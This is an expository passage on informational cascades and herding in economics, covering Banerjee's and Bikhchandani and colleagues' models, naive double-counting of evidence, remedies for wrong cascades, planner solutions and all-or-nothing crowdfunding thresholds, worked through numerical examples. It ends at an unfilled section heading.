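
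Now suppose that Carol used her own signal instead and that everyone behind her knew this. If she adopted, Dan would know that she had drawn an H, and he would adopt too. If she rejected, he would know that she had drawn an L, and the social belief would fall to 0.567. Dan's own signal would then decide what he did. Overall, his chance of being right would rise from 0.753 to 0.806, so he would gain exactly the 0.053 that Carol gave up. (The two amounts are equal at any signal accuracy.)

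People further back would gain more than Dan, because his action might now reveal his signal as well. Far down the line, people would be right with probability 0.835. In a line of 100 people, Carol's chance of choosing correctly would fall by 0.053, while the 97 people after her would together make almost eight more correct choices on average. But none of them pays her for the information, so she has no reason to provide it.

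The harm requires at least three people, because if Bob is last in line, no one after him could have used his signal. Banerjee notes that with only two people, the outcome in his model is as good as it can be, given that people see only actions.

Banerjee argues that people follow others into error because choices stop being sufficient statistics, meaning that they no longer fully summarize what the choosers knew. In the example, Ann, Bob and Carol have equally good information, but each successive choice passes on less of it. Ann's adoption is 2.33 times as likely if the option is good as if it is bad, which makes it as informative as an H signal. For Bob's adoption the ratio is only 1.31, because he may have tossed a coin. For Carol's it is 1, so her adoption reveals nothing.

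### How confident should a follower be?

At this accuracy, the social belief stays at 0.753 even after a million adoptions, so a rational person in the crowd knows that such crowds are wrong about a quarter of the time.

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, show that a similar limit applies to any rational person, however much or little she sees of what others do. If the option is equally likely to be good or bad at the start, then

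$$\Pr(\text{belief that it is good} \ge q \mid \text{bad}) \le \frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Suppose a rational person evaluates 1,000 good options and 1,000 bad ones. Of the options she is at least 99 percent sure are good, at least 99 percent must be good. Even if these include all 1,000 good options, they can include only about 10 bad ones. The probability that she becomes at least 99 percent sure that a given bad option is good is therefore at most 1/99.

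Rational crowds can therefore be wrong often, but they are rarely both wrong and confident. Eyster and Rabin conclude that the rational model cannot readily explain manias in which a whole society firmly believes something false.

### What if people count the same evidence twice?

Eyster and Rabin propose a different model for such cases. Their naive observer assumes that each earlier person acted only on a private signal. She makes this mistake because she overlooks that they were also learning from one another, not because she believes they are unsophisticated.

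If this observer sees ten people adopt, she counts ten independent H signals. With a signal accuracy of 0.7, that gives odds of (7/3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1, and a belief of 99.98 percent. A rational observer who saw the same ten people adopt would have a belief of only 75.3 percent.

In the two-action model, naive and rational people behave identically, so their choices don't reveal which kind they are. They differ in how much new evidence would change their decision. After ten adoptions, a rational person would reject the option if she knew of two L signals, including her own, while a naive person would need to know of eleven.

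Naive inference can also change the outcome when people have more ways to act. Eyster and Rabin combine arbitrarily strong signals with the earlier set-up in which each person picks a number between 0 and 1 and loses the square of her error. Rational people then learn the truth, and each needs to look only at the previous person's number, which already reflects all the earlier evidence.

A naive Carol counts Ann's signal twice, once from Ann's number and once as part of Bob's. Dan counts it four times, because it is in Ann's number once, in Bob's once and in Carol's twice. The tenth person counts Ann's signal 256 times and her own once. If the first few signals are misleading, later ones may never outweigh them.

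In simulations with the signals from the earlier worked case, where beliefs range from 0 to 1, naive people became practically certain of the wrong answer about 11 percent of the time. Eyster and Rabin also prove that naive beliefs in this setting always end in certainty, right or wrong. Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"*, found a gap in that proof and fixed it without changing the conclusion.

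Watching others never makes a rational person worse off on average than choosing alone, but it can make a naive person worse off. Suppose the penalty is the fourth power of the error instead of its square. Someone who ignored all evidence and always chose 1/2 would lose 1/16, while a naive person late in the line loses about 1/9 on average, because she is certain of the wrong answer about one time in nine.

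The mistake comes from combining sources that overlap. If each person in this setting saw only the previous person's number, naive people would do as well as rational ones. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) describe a later result by Eyster and Rabin that rational people should, in virtually all settings, imitate only to a limited extent. Often they should even move against some earlier choices, to correct for evidence that they would otherwise count more than once. (A later section looks at whether people make this correction in experiments.)

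### Does knowing about cascades help people escape them?

*Logical Models of Informational Cascades* (Baltag, Christoff and colleagues, 2013) examines whether people who understand how cascades arise can avoid a wrong one. It uses dynamic epistemic logic, a formal method for tracking what people know, including what they know about one another's knowledge, as new events occur.

In the classroom urn game, each person privately draws one of three balls and publicly guesses whether she drew from the mostly white urn or the mostly black one. If she thinks the two urns are equally likely, she guesses the one that matches the color of her ball.

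The model starts with a list of possible situations, each with its odds. Each draw splits every situation in two, one for each colour. Each guess then rules out the situations in which the person would have guessed differently. Suppose the urn is the mostly black one, but Ann draws white and guesses the mostly white urn. Everyone can rule out the situations in which she drew black, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of the mostly white urn. Bob also draws white and makes the same guess, which raises the odds to 4 to 1.

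Carol draws black, which lowers her odds to 2 to 1 in favour of the mostly white urn, so she still guesses that urn. She would have made the same guess after drawing white, so the others learn nothing about her draw from it. Everyone knew this before she spoke, everyone knew that everyone knew it, and so on. Baltag and colleagues prove that the same is true of every later person, whatever that person draws.

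Everyone in the group can therefore know that they are in a cascade and still remain in it. Dan knows he should disregard Carol's guess, but Ann's and Bob's draws together still outweigh his own. He also knows that when the first two draws match, they are four times as likely to point to the right urn as to the wrong one. If he went against the crowd just because it was in a cascade, he would be wrong more often.

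The same cascade forms in a second model, where people don't need to be able to apply Bayes' rule. They count the pieces of evidence for each urn and choose the urn with more, but they still understand which guesses reveal a draw.

These proofs show that followers can take full account of their own evidence and still rationally act against it. Carol gives her black ball its full weight, and it halves the odds, but that isn't enough to change her guess. The proofs don't show that people in any actual crowd reason this well, since naive people would make the same guesses.

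Knowing about cascades can still help someone who has better evidence than the others. Suppose ten people whose signals have an accuracy of 0.7 have adopted an option, and the next person receives an L signal with an accuracy of 0.8. If she knows that the crowd's behaviour justifies only a 0.753 probability that the option is good, her L lowers it to 0.43 and she rejects. If she treated each of the ten adoptions as independent evidence, she would adopt too.

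Baltag and colleagues call these cases "epistemic Tragedies of the Commons", after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by grazing more animals. In both cases, each person's sensible choice harms the group. But learning from others does not use up their evidence the way grazing uses up grass. The group suffers because people stop adding to the shared evidence, which is more like everyone using a public service that nobody wants to fund.

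### What should a follower do, believe and report?

In the basic model, Carol has seen two adoptions and received an L signal. She should believe that the option is good with probability 0.567, so if she cares only about her own payoff, she should adopt. If someone asks what she has learned for herself, the informative answer is that her signal was an L.

People lose information when they treat these three answers as one. If Carol only recommends adopting, Dan learns nothing about her signal, because she would have recommended the same if her signal had been H. If she states her exact belief, he can work out her signal, since an H would have raised her belief to 0.877.

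Even then, Dan has to remember that her belief already takes Ann's and Bob's adoptions into account. If he treated her 0.567 as new evidence for the option, he would raise the social belief from 0.753 to 0.80, when her signal should lower it to 0.567.

Carol has no reason to lie about her signal in the basic model. But Banerjee points out that if people gained even slightly from others choosing the same option, everyone would want to claim a signal that matched their own choice. He suggests that this, along with the difficulty of enforcing a contract to exchange an idea, may explain why people do not simply buy and sell signals.

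Carol's best choice also depends on whose success she cares about. Baltag and colleagues describe a person who relies only on her own observations as "irrational" from her own perspective, even though she helps the group. But if Carol held the same belief of 0.567 and cared about each later person as much as herself, she would do better to follow her own signal whenever at least two people came after her, provided they knew she was doing so.

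### How can a cascade be told apart from other kinds of conformity?

The basic model leaves out sanctions for deviating, a preference for conformity, and the benefits of using what others use, which can also make people act alike. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that conformity from these causes becomes harder to disrupt as more people join, whereas a little new information can overturn a cascade even after a million adoptions.

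Sudden change is therefore a sign of a cascade, but not proof of one, because behaviour enforced by sanctions can also shift suddenly under particular conditions, as Bikhchandani and colleagues acknowledge. Nor does a lack of sudden change show that people aren't following others for information. Naive people do so, as people in a cascade do, but their growing confidence makes the herd hard to disrupt.

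Concern for reputation may also cause herding. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, consider managers who want the labour market to think they are able. In their model, able managers tend to receive similar signals, so a manager who disagrees with an earlier one risks looking less able. She may therefore copy him and ignore her own valuable information. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a published comment, show that such herding does not generally require able managers' signals to be more closely correlated.

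Scharfstein and Stein's managers can herd harmfully even when there are only two of them, unlike the people in Banerjee's model. Banerjee accepts that the managers' kind of incentives are common in asset markets, but sees no obvious equivalent when people decide how many children to have or whether to adopt a new technology.

One way to separate a cascade from the other explanations is to show people earlier choices that they know came from a lottery. Such choices contain no information about which option is better, so a person who follows others only to learn from them would stop following. Someone who wants company, or a product that many others use, would still have a reason to follow. Each explanation suggests its own test:

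| Why people act alike | What would point to this explanation |
|---|---|
| Information cascade | People follow informed choices but not choices they know to be random |
| Sanctions | People stop conforming when nobody who could punish them can see their choice |
| Taste for conformity | People conform in private, even if they know the other option is better and gain no practical benefit from shared use |
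| Gains from shared use | The practical benefit grows with the number of users, even when everyone already knows the option's quality |
| Reputation | A manager copies others when an employer is judging her ability, but uses her own information when investing her own money in private |

If a crowded restaurant means a longer wait, convenience cannot explain why diners join the crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that conformity is stronger evidence of a cascade when acting alike has a drawback like this.

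Several causes can act together. Early buyers of a video system might copy one another because they are unsure which system is better. Once most households own the same one, film companies have a reason to support it, and later buyers may choose it even if they know the other was better.

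## How can a wrong cascade be prevented or broken?

A cascade depends on the evidence of the few people who chose before it began, so a little new evidence can end it, however many people have joined since. In the basic model, adopting costs 1/2, each signal is right with probability 0.7 and indifferent people toss a coin. The social belief in an up cascade is 0.753. If somebody then publishes an L signal as accurate as a private one, the social belief falls to 0.567, low enough for the next person to use her own signal again. She adopts if she draws an H, but an L lowers her belief to 0.36 and she rejects.

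If she adopts, the social belief returns to 0.753 and the cascade resumes. If she and the person after her both reject, a down cascade begins. Overall, a single public L turns a wrong up cascade into a correct down cascade with probability 0.62, and a correct up cascade into a wrong down cascade with probability 0.11.

Bikhchandani and colleagues show in their 1992 article that a public signal can break a cascade even if it is weaker than a private one. It only has to outweigh the last action before the cascade began, which here is Bob's adoption. Since Bob may have tossed a coin, a public signal that is right 57 percent of the time is enough, even after a million adoptions.

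They also simulated a line of 1,000 people in which an extra signal occasionally became public. Every signal was correct with probability 0.75. Without public signals, the line ended up in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. This rose to 0.86 with an average of one public signal per 1,000 people, and to 0.98 with an average of ten. The majority of ten such signals alone, with ties settled by a coin toss, would be right only about 95 percent of the time. The crowd does better because a public signal that breaks a cascade also leads people to reveal their private signals for a while.

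Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible real case among 84 corn growers in a New Mexico village. None planted a new hybrid in 1945, but 60 percent did in 1947, because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. In 1949 only 3 percent did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. This is weak evidence that cascades are fragile, because by then the villagers could judge the corn by eating it and did not have to rely on what their neighbours planted.

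### Why do fads come and go?

A cascade can also break because people suspect that the state has changed, even if it has not. In an example from the 1992 article, signals are 90 percent accurate and a cascade has formed among the first 100 people. Before the next person chooses, there is a 10 percent chance that the state is redrawn at random. Half of these redraws leave it unchanged, so the chance of an actual change is 5 percent.

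This possibility lowers the social belief in an up cascade from 0.940 to 0.896. A single L now outweighs it, so the 101st person follows her own signal. If she and the next person both draw an L, a down cascade begins. This happens with a probability of 9.35 percent, and slower reversals bring the total to about 10.3 percent. Behaviour in a cascade therefore changes about twice as often as the state does, because people were never very sure that the crowd was right. If they could see one another's signals, their behaviour would change only about 5 percent of the time.

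In this example, a chance of change below 4.5 percent would have left the cascade intact. With a signal accuracy of 0.7, the chance would have to be above 10.5 percent to break it. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a 1998 model by Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith in which the state can change at any time. Cascades still form in that model but do not last, because old actions gradually become less relevant until somebody goes back to using her own signal.

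### When does more information make the crowd worse?

Suppose Ann, who chooses first, has a signal that is right with probability 0.71, while everyone else's is still right with probability 0.7. Bob infers her signal, which outweighs his own, so he copies her, and so does everyone after him. The crowd relies on her signal alone and is right with probability 0.71, compared with 0.753 if Ann were no better informed than the others.

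If Ann's accuracy is 0.69 instead, Bob follows his own signal whenever it conflicts with hers, so later people learn both signals. The results for other accuracies are as follows:

| Accuracy of Ann's signal | Probability that the crowd is eventually right |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |

A public report released before anyone acts affects the crowd in the same way as Ann's choice. If the report is slightly more accurate than a private signal, the first two people gain a little, since each would otherwise have been right with probability 0.7, and the losses begin with Carol. In their survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that such a report makes everybody worse off, which is not quite right for the first two people.

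An even weaker report can do harm when there are more than two possible signals. The 1992 article gives an example with low, middle and high signals and a public report that is right only 51 percent of the time. Without the report, Ann rejects only if she draws the low signal, so Bob can infer her signal from a rejection. If the report is unfavourable, she also rejects with the middle signal, and Bob can't tell which of the two she drew. His expected gain falls from 0.0425 to 0.0311, because he loses more from the change in Ann's behaviour than he gains from the report.

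The timing of a report can matter more than its accuracy. In the basic model, a report with an accuracy of 0.71 leaves the crowd right with probability 0.71 if it comes out before anyone acts, but 0.84 if it comes out once a cascade has begun. By then, actions no longer reveal private signals, so the report adds evidence without hiding any. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that once a cascade has begun, everyone welcomes public information if their private signals are equally accurate. They therefore question whether health authorities should rush to publish sketchy findings, such as early reports on the benefits of oat bran. Compelling evidence, such as that on smoking, is likely to help everyone whenever it appears.

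### What do the remedies cost early movers?

A simple way to prevent a cascade is to stop the first few people from seeing one another's choices. If 11 people choose independently, the majority is right 92 percent of the time, and everyone after them can follow it. But each of the 11 is right only 70 percent of the time. Most of them would have done slightly better by watching the others, and together they make an average of 0.45 more mistakes than if they had. Each later person makes about 0.17 fewer mistakes on average, so three of them are enough to make up for this.

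With 100 people in line, hiding the first 19 people's choices from one another reduces the expected number of mistakes from about 25 to about 8. Banerjee proposes the same remedy for his model. If half of the people have signals and half of the signals are right, then among 20 people who choose independently, at least two will find the right option with probability 0.976. Everyone else can then identify that option from the matching choices. Banerjee suggests that people might all agree to this arrangement before they knew their places in line, though those at the front would have little reason to accept it afterward.

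Some institutions already work partly this way. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention "Super Tuesday", when several southern US states held their presidential primaries on the same day, partly to avoid the effects of voting one after another. They also advise patients who want a second opinion to consider not telling the second doctor what the first one said.

Dividing people into separate groups does little harm to early movers. Each group has its own first two people, who are right only 70 percent of the time, so splitting one long line into three adds an average of about 0.27 mistakes in total. Each group may fall into its own cascade, but a newcomer who sees where three groups ended up can follow the majority. At a signal accuracy of 0.7, she is then right with probability 0.85, compared with 0.753 if she had seen only one group. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that keeping groups apart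 at first and combining them later may be better for society. The benefit depends on the groups being truly separate, since groups that copy one another provide little independent evidence.

#### Let the least expert speak first

According to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, and US Navy courts do something similar. Suppose one panel member's signal is right with probability 0.8 and each of the others' is right with probability 0.7. If the expert speaks first, everyone follows her, and the panel is right with probability 0.8.

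If the expert speaks third, she still follows her own signal, even when the first two agree on the opposite. Later members can then learn from three people, and those far down the line are right with probability 0.86. The expert loses nothing by speaking third, but the first two speakers each give up 0.1 because they could otherwise have copied her.

Somebody usually has to make the less-informed people speak first. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that if people lose something by waiting, the best-informed person has the least reason to wait and is likely to go first. Even when the less-informed speak first, cascades tend to form quickly unless each new speaker is better informed than all the earlier ones combined.

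#### Rely on a few overconfident people

The survey also describes work by Bernardo and Welch on people who overestimate how accurate their own signals are. Suppose Bob slightly overestimates his accuracy and everyone else knows it. If his signal conflicts with Ann's choice, he follows his signal instead of tossing a coin, as he otherwise would. The crowd's eventual chance of being right rises from 0.753 to 0.806, and Bob is no worse off, because his own chance of being right is 0.7 either way.

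An overconfident person who ignores a cascade is less likely to choose correctly, but she helps everyone who chooses after her. A few such people are useful, but if nobody ever followed anyone else, each person would be right only 70 percent of the time.

Slightly underestimating the accuracy of other people's signals can have a similar effect. According to Brandl and colleagues, Arieli and others showed in 2025 that, with some kinds of unbounded signals, this mistake makes the expected total number of wrong choices finite when it would otherwise be infinite.

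#### Publish reasons as well as actions

If Carol publishes her L signal, she can follow the crowd without hiding what she knows. If everyone publishes their signal, the eleventh person in line chooses correctly 92 percent of the time. Eleven people who chose independently would give those after them the same evidence, but each would be right only 70 percent of the time.

The 1992 simulation suggests that having one person in every hundred publish their signal can be enough to prevent most wrong cascades. However, stated reasons are harder to believe than actions, because they may not commit a person to anything the way actions do.

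### Can rewards make people use their own signals?

Someone else can compensate a person for what she expects to lose by going against the crowd. In the basic model's up cascade, Carol expects to gain 0.067 from adopting when she has an L. If she is offered slightly more than this to reject, she will reject with an L but still adopt with an H, so her action will reveal her signal. She draws an L about 40 percent of the time, so the average payment is about 0.027. The people after her gain more than this in total from learning her signal.

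In this model, the payment needed to break a cascade does not rise with the size of the crowd, because the social belief stays the same while the cascade lasts. But if a payment leads people to reveal their signals and several more adopt, the evidence for adopting grows, and the next person will need a larger payment to go against it.

Banerjee suggests giving everyone who finds the right option the same reward and heavily punishing anyone who follows others to a wrong one. In his model, people would then follow others only when they were certain the option was right, as they are when two independent signals match. Somebody would have to find out later which option was right and who had copied whom. People without signals would also be worse off, because they could no longer improve their chances by copying.

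Rewards for being different can also increase herding, as Heinsalu showed, because they make conformity more informative.

### What would a planner who cared about later people do?

Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, work out how people should behave to maximise everyone's total payoff, with each person counting for somewhat less than the one before. Smith and Sørensen (2005), in an earlier version, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, describe a planner who can tell people how to respond to their signals but cannot see the signals or the state. They criticise Banerjee's measure of efficiency because it covers only the long-run average and so ignores what early people lose.

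The planner still lets people herd, but only on stronger evidence than they would require. The more weight the planner gives to later people, the stronger that evidence must be. We can see the trade-off by applying a simple rule to the basic model. Everyone follows her own signal until one action leads the other by a set number of people, and everyone after that joins the majority.

| Lead required before people follow | Average number of people who choose first | Probability that the crowd is right | Average mistakes among 100 people |
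|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.4 | 0.845 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.927 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 9.3 | 0.967 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 12.1 | 0.986 | 4.9 |
| 6 | 14.8 | 0.994 | 5.0 |

For 100 people, a required lead of five works best. With a larger lead, the extra mistakes by early people outweigh the benefit to later ones. The rule does better than hiding the first 19 choices because people stop relying on their own signals as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In a longer line, a larger lead would be worth the extra early mistakes, but a wrong herd would always be possible.

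Smith and Sørensen therefore attribute herding partly to selfishness and partly to the small number of possible actions, which limits what people can express. If everyone cared about later people as much as the planner does, following the planner's instructions would be an equilibrium. Wrong herds would still be possible with bounded signals, unless people were infinitely patient.

Smith and colleagues find that, under a condition on how signals are distributed, the planner's solution is *contrarian*. People should lean against the action that currently looks better to them, choosing it only if their own evidence supports it strongly enough. Under the same condition, a cascade can never start after the first person.

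Selfish people would not follow these instructions on their own. Under the simple rule with a required lead of five, a person who sees a lead of four and draws an L must reject the option, although she thinks it is good with probability 0.927. Smith and colleagues propose rewarding people whom the next person imitates. As Brandl and colleagues explain, the payment depends on the social belief, the person's own action and the next person's action. The payer therefore does not need to know anyone's signal or wait to learn whether the option was good.

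Incentives matter more in *Stationary social learning in a changing environment* (2022), where the state keeps changing and people must pay for their own information. When people choose for themselves, their average payoff often stays below the best possible level, even if changes are extremely rare. A planner could bring the average payoff as close to that level as desired if changes were rare enough.

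### Does paying for better evidence help?

A sponsor could offer a bounty to anyone who proves that an option is good. Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025) find in *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade* that such a bounty reduces one kind of error but can increase the other. In their main example, signals are correct 75% of the time, and each person can pay 0.7 for a public test before choosing. If the option is good, the test proves it half the time, which earns the tester a bounty of 2, twice the value of choosing correctly. If the option is bad, the test always fails.

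| | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong up cascade when the option is bad | 4/13, or 0.31 | 0 |
| Wrong down cascade when the option is good | 1/13, or 0.08 | about 0.14 |

Wrong up cascades disappear because a person with an H will still pay for a test when she would otherwise have joined the crowd. Her decision to test reveals her signal, and if the option is bad, the test fails and lowers the social belief that it is good. But good options also fail the test half the time. After Ann draws an H and her test fails, the social belief is 0.6 instead of 0.75, and two L signals in a row are then enough to start a down cascade.

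If good and bad options are equally common, the average probability of a wrong cascade falls from 0.19 to 0.07. This comparison leaves out the cost of the tests. A larger bounty is not always better. In another example, with an accuracy of 2/3 and a test that costs 0.2, the chance of wrongly abandoning a good option is 1/7 without tests. A bounty of 0.25 lowers it to 1/9, but a bounty of 0.5 lowers it only to 1/8. More people find proof with the larger bounty, but more failed tests also disrupt cascades that would have been correct.

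A planner could instead pay to make private signals more accurate. *Steering the Herd* (2025) considers a planner who sets the accuracy of each person's signal in turn. It compares a planner who wants people to choose well with one who wants them all to choose a particular action, right or wrong. In *Observational Learning with a Budget* (Wu, Poojary and Berry, 2025), the planner divides a fixed budget between raising the chance of an H when the option is good and raising the chance of an L when it is bad.

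They find that spending the whole budget can make the crowd less likely to be right. If both chances are 0.7 and indifferent people follow their own signals, the crowd is right with probability 0.84. A slight increase in only one of the two chances reduces this to about 0.75. If the planner makes L signals slightly more common for bad options, for example, an H becomes slightly stronger evidence than an L. Bob then adopts if Ann does, even if he has an L, so a single adoption starts a cascade. If the budget is small and can improve only one of the two chances, it is better not to spend it.

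The drop depends on people following their own signals when an H and an L cancel exactly and leave them indifferent. If they tossed a coin instead, the crowd would be right with probability 0.753 before any improvement, and slightly improving one of the chances would do almost no harm.

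## What changes when a project needs several supporters?

The exercise-bike company Peloton raised some of its early money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding website where people pledge money to new projects. Peloton set a goal of $250,000, and 297 people pledged $307,332. Under the usual crowdfunding rule, nobody pays if the pledges fall short of the goal. Unlike a diner choosing a restaurant, a backer needs enough other people to join her before she pays or receives anything.

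Cong and Xiao (2017), in *Up-Cascaded Wisdom of the Crowd*, added this all-or-nothing rule to the basic cascade model. The finished article by Cong and Xiao appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024. As before, people choose in a fixed order, each with one private signal, and see all earlier choices. Each of N people supports or rejects a project, which goes ahead only if at least T of them support it. The number T is the support threshold, and T = 1 gives back the classic model:

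| | Payoff in the classic model (T = 1) | Payoff with a support threshold T |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Support a good project | 1 − C | 1 − C if at least T people support it, otherwise 0 |
| Support a bad project | −C | −C if at least T people support it, otherwise 0 |

In the classic model, a person's expected gain from supporting is the probability that the project is good, minus C. With a threshold, it is

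$$\Pr(\text{good and goes ahead})\,(1-C)\;-\;\Pr(\text{bad and goes ahead})\,C.$$

She calculates both probabilities assuming she supports the project, because her support may change what later people do. If T is 1, her support guarantees that the project goes ahead, and the formula reduces to the classic one. If T is 2 or more, her payoff can depend on people who have not chosen yet, so she has to consider what they will infer from her action.

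### A worked example with three people

Suppose that Ann, Bob and Carol are the only potential supporters, signals are right with probability 0.7, and supporting costs 0.6. In the classic model, a rejection by Ann ends all support, because even an H signal would raise Bob's belief only to 0.5, which is below the cost.

Now suppose the project needs two supporters. Ann has again rejected, and Bob has an H. His belief is still 0.5, so he would not pay 0.6 for certain. But he will pay only if Carol also supports, and she will do that only if she has an H. The probability that she does is 0.7 if the project is good and 0.3 if it is bad, so Bob's expected gain from supporting is

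$$0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.05.$$

Bob therefore supports the project. If Carol has an H, she counts two H signals and one L, which gives her a belief of 0.7, and she completes the total. If she has an L, her belief is 0.3, so she rejects and Bob gets his money back.

Suppose instead that Ann supports and Bob draws an L. His belief is again 0.5, but this time his support would be enough for the project to go ahead. He would pay 0.6 for something worth 0.5 on average, an expected loss of 0.10, so he rejects and leaves the decision to Carol.

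All the possible combinations of signals lead to these choices:

| Signals of Ann, Bob and Carol | Supporters if T = 1 | Supporters if T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H, H, H or H, H, L | all three | all three |
| H, L, H | Ann and Carol | Ann and Carol |
| H, L, L | Ann | Ann, but the project does not go ahead |
| L, H, H | nobody | Bob and Carol |
| L, H, L | nobody | Bob, but the project does not go ahead |
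| L, L, H | nobody | Carol, but the project does not go ahead |
| L, L, L | nobody | nobody |

With T = 2, the project goes ahead whenever at least two of the three people have an H. This happens with probability 0.784 if the project is good and 0.216 if it is bad, the same as if the three had pooled their signals and followed the majority.

The threshold changes people's payoffs in only two rows of the table. After H, L, L, Ann would have paid 0.6 in the classic model for a project with a 0.3 chance of being good, and now she pays nothing. After L, H, H, Bob and Carol would both have missed a project with a 0.7 chance of being good, and now they each gain 0.1 on average. Each combination has a probability of 0.105, so the first change adds 0.0315 to the group's total expected gain and the second adds 0.021, raising it from 0.2025 to 0.255.

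Everyone's expected gain rises, Ann's from 0.05 to 0.0815, Bob's from 0.071 to 0.0815 and Carol's from 0.0815 to 0.092. Ann's rises the most because she has the least information when she chooses. The total would be 0.276 if all three joined every project that went ahead, but after H, L, H or L, H, H, the person with the L has already rejected the project.

### The gatekeeper

Cong and Xiao call the person whose support would bring a project to its threshold the *gatekeeper*. When Ann has rejected and Bob has supported, Carol is the gatekeeper. Bob in effect delegates his decision to her. This is safe for him because she pays the same cost and receives the same value as he does, but has seen more.

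The proof in a 2021 draft by Cong and Xiao shows that the same reasoning covers any number of people. Suppose a project needs ten supporters and someone near the front of the line has an H. If she supports, later people correctly infer her signal, so the gatekeeper knows everything she knows, plus whatever the people in between have revealed. The gatekeeper supports only if all this evidence indicates that the project is worth at least its cost. So whenever the early supporter has to pay, she can expect to at least break even. She need not believe the project is worth its cost when she chooses, and in the example Bob doesn't.

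Ban and Koren (2020) describe a related protection in *Mutual Insurance and Delegation in Sequential Fundraising*. In their first example, a son's idea will go ahead only if both his parents approve. Each parent gains 1 if the idea turns out well and loses 1 if it turns out badly. Suppose Dad, who decides first, gives the idea a 40 percent chance. If the decision were his alone, he would lose 0.2 on average by approving. But if Mom approves only when she has an H that is right 70 percent of the time, Dad's expected gain from approving is 0.4 × 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.3, or 0.10. Mom's veto removes a larger share of the cases in which he would lose than of those in which he would gain. Ban and Koren call this "mutual insurance".

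### Why people with an L do not support

People with an L don't support the project, even though early supporters are well protected, because the protection works only if later people interpret early support correctly.

Suppose Ann has rejected and Bob also has an L, so he gives the project a 0.155 chance of being good. If he supports it, Carol will think he has an H. If she also has an H, she will count two H signals and one L, believe the project is good with probability 0.7 and support it. Bob knows that the true count in that case is two L signals and one H, which makes the probability only 0.3. He would lose 0.11 on average by misleading Carol in this way, so he rejects.

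In general, when a person with an L supports, later people add one to the net count instead of subtracting one, so their count is two higher than the true one. Let k̄ be the *break-even count*, the lowest net count at which the project is worth its cost. In the example k̄ is 1, since a net count of 1 gives a belief of 0.7 and a net count of 0 gives only 0.5. Cong and Xiao show that the social belief never rises above the level for k̄ + 1, because an up cascade starts there and people stop revealing their signals. So if a person with an L misleads the others and the project goes ahead, the true count is at most k̄ − 1, which is too low to justify the cost.

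The danger of misleading others matters when a person's own support would not complete the total, as when Ann has rejected and Bob is deciding. In their three-person illustration, Cong and Xiao use this danger to explain why Bob rejects when Ann has supported and he has an L. The explanation is not needed there, because Bob's support would complete the total and Carol's choice could not affect his payoff.

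Whether people choose one after another or all at once also matters. *The Crowdfunding Game* (2017) describes three people who decide at the same time whether to pledge. The product is supplied only if all three do. If the other two pledge only with an H, a person with an L should pledge too, because the product will be supplied only if both of the others have an H, and two H signals outweigh one L. So everyone following their own signal can't be an equilibrium.

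Suppose a project needs pledges from all three people, with a signal accuracy of 0.7 and a cost of 0.6. If they decide at the same time, a person with an L gains 0.021 on average by pledging. If they decide in turn and she goes first, her pledge makes Bob think she has an H. Bob then pledges if he has an H too, and Carol follows whatever her signal. The first person now loses 0.042 on average by pledging. She therefore has a reason to act on her own signal, because the others can see her pledge and misread it.

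### Which cascades can still start?

Cong and Xiao prove that, under certain conventions explained below, people behave as follows for any given cost and threshold, as long as the project can still reach its threshold:

| Supporters so far | Net count | What the next person does |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than T − 1 | k̄ or lower | Follows her own signal |
| T − 1 or more | k̄ or k̄ − 1 | Follows her own signal |
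| Any number | k̄ + 1 or higher | Supports whatever her signal (up cascade) |
| T − 1 or more | Below k̄ − 1 | Rejects whatever her signal (down cascade) |

A down cascade cannot start until T − 1 people have supported the project, because until then people with an H support it even after a run of rejections. An up cascade can start earlier, when the net count reaches k̄ + 1, because even a person with an L then thinks the project is worth its cost. She also needn't worry about misleading later people, who know that she would support it with either signal. Cong and Xiao summarize this asymmetry in their 2017 draft, writing that fundraising "may succeed rapidly but never fails rapidly".

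Once T − 1 people have supported the project, the next supporter is certain to pay, so everyone from then on faces the same decision as in the classic model. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, joins the line in the example and the threshold stays at 2. Ann rejects, Bob supports and Carol rejects, so the net count is −1. Even if Dan drew an H, his belief would be only 0.5, so he rejects whatever he draws.

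A threshold that is low compared with the size of the crowd therefore gives little protection against a down cascade. Suppose two of 1,000 people must support the project and the first three reject it. If the fourth has an H, she supports, but this raises the net count only to −2. The fifth person is now the gatekeeper, and even an H would raise his belief only to 0.3. He rejects, and so do the other 995, so the threshold has prevented a down cascade only until the first supporter appears.

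Ban and Koren find a similar effect when some people are better informed than others. In their model, gains and losses are equal, and each person knows the accuracy of her own signal but not of other people's. If the greatest possible accuracy is 0.7 and the project needs one more supporter, a down cascade starts when the social belief falls below 0.3. The limit drops to 0.155 if the project needs two more supporters, 0.073 if it needs three, and about 0.0002 if it needs ten. At each limit, the required number of supporters, each with the strongest possible H, would bring the belief back to exactly 1/2.

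In this model, however, early people sometimes support the project whatever their signals are, so their choices reveal nothing about those signals. Ban and Koren call this "delegation". It differs from an up cascade because the social belief isn't high enough for everyone to support automatically, and later people still use their own signals. People delegate only if they can trust that those after them know something. Ban and Koren find that when signal accuracies are spread evenly over a range, nobody delegates if the range includes signals no better than a coin toss.

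### How does a proposer choose the price and the threshold?

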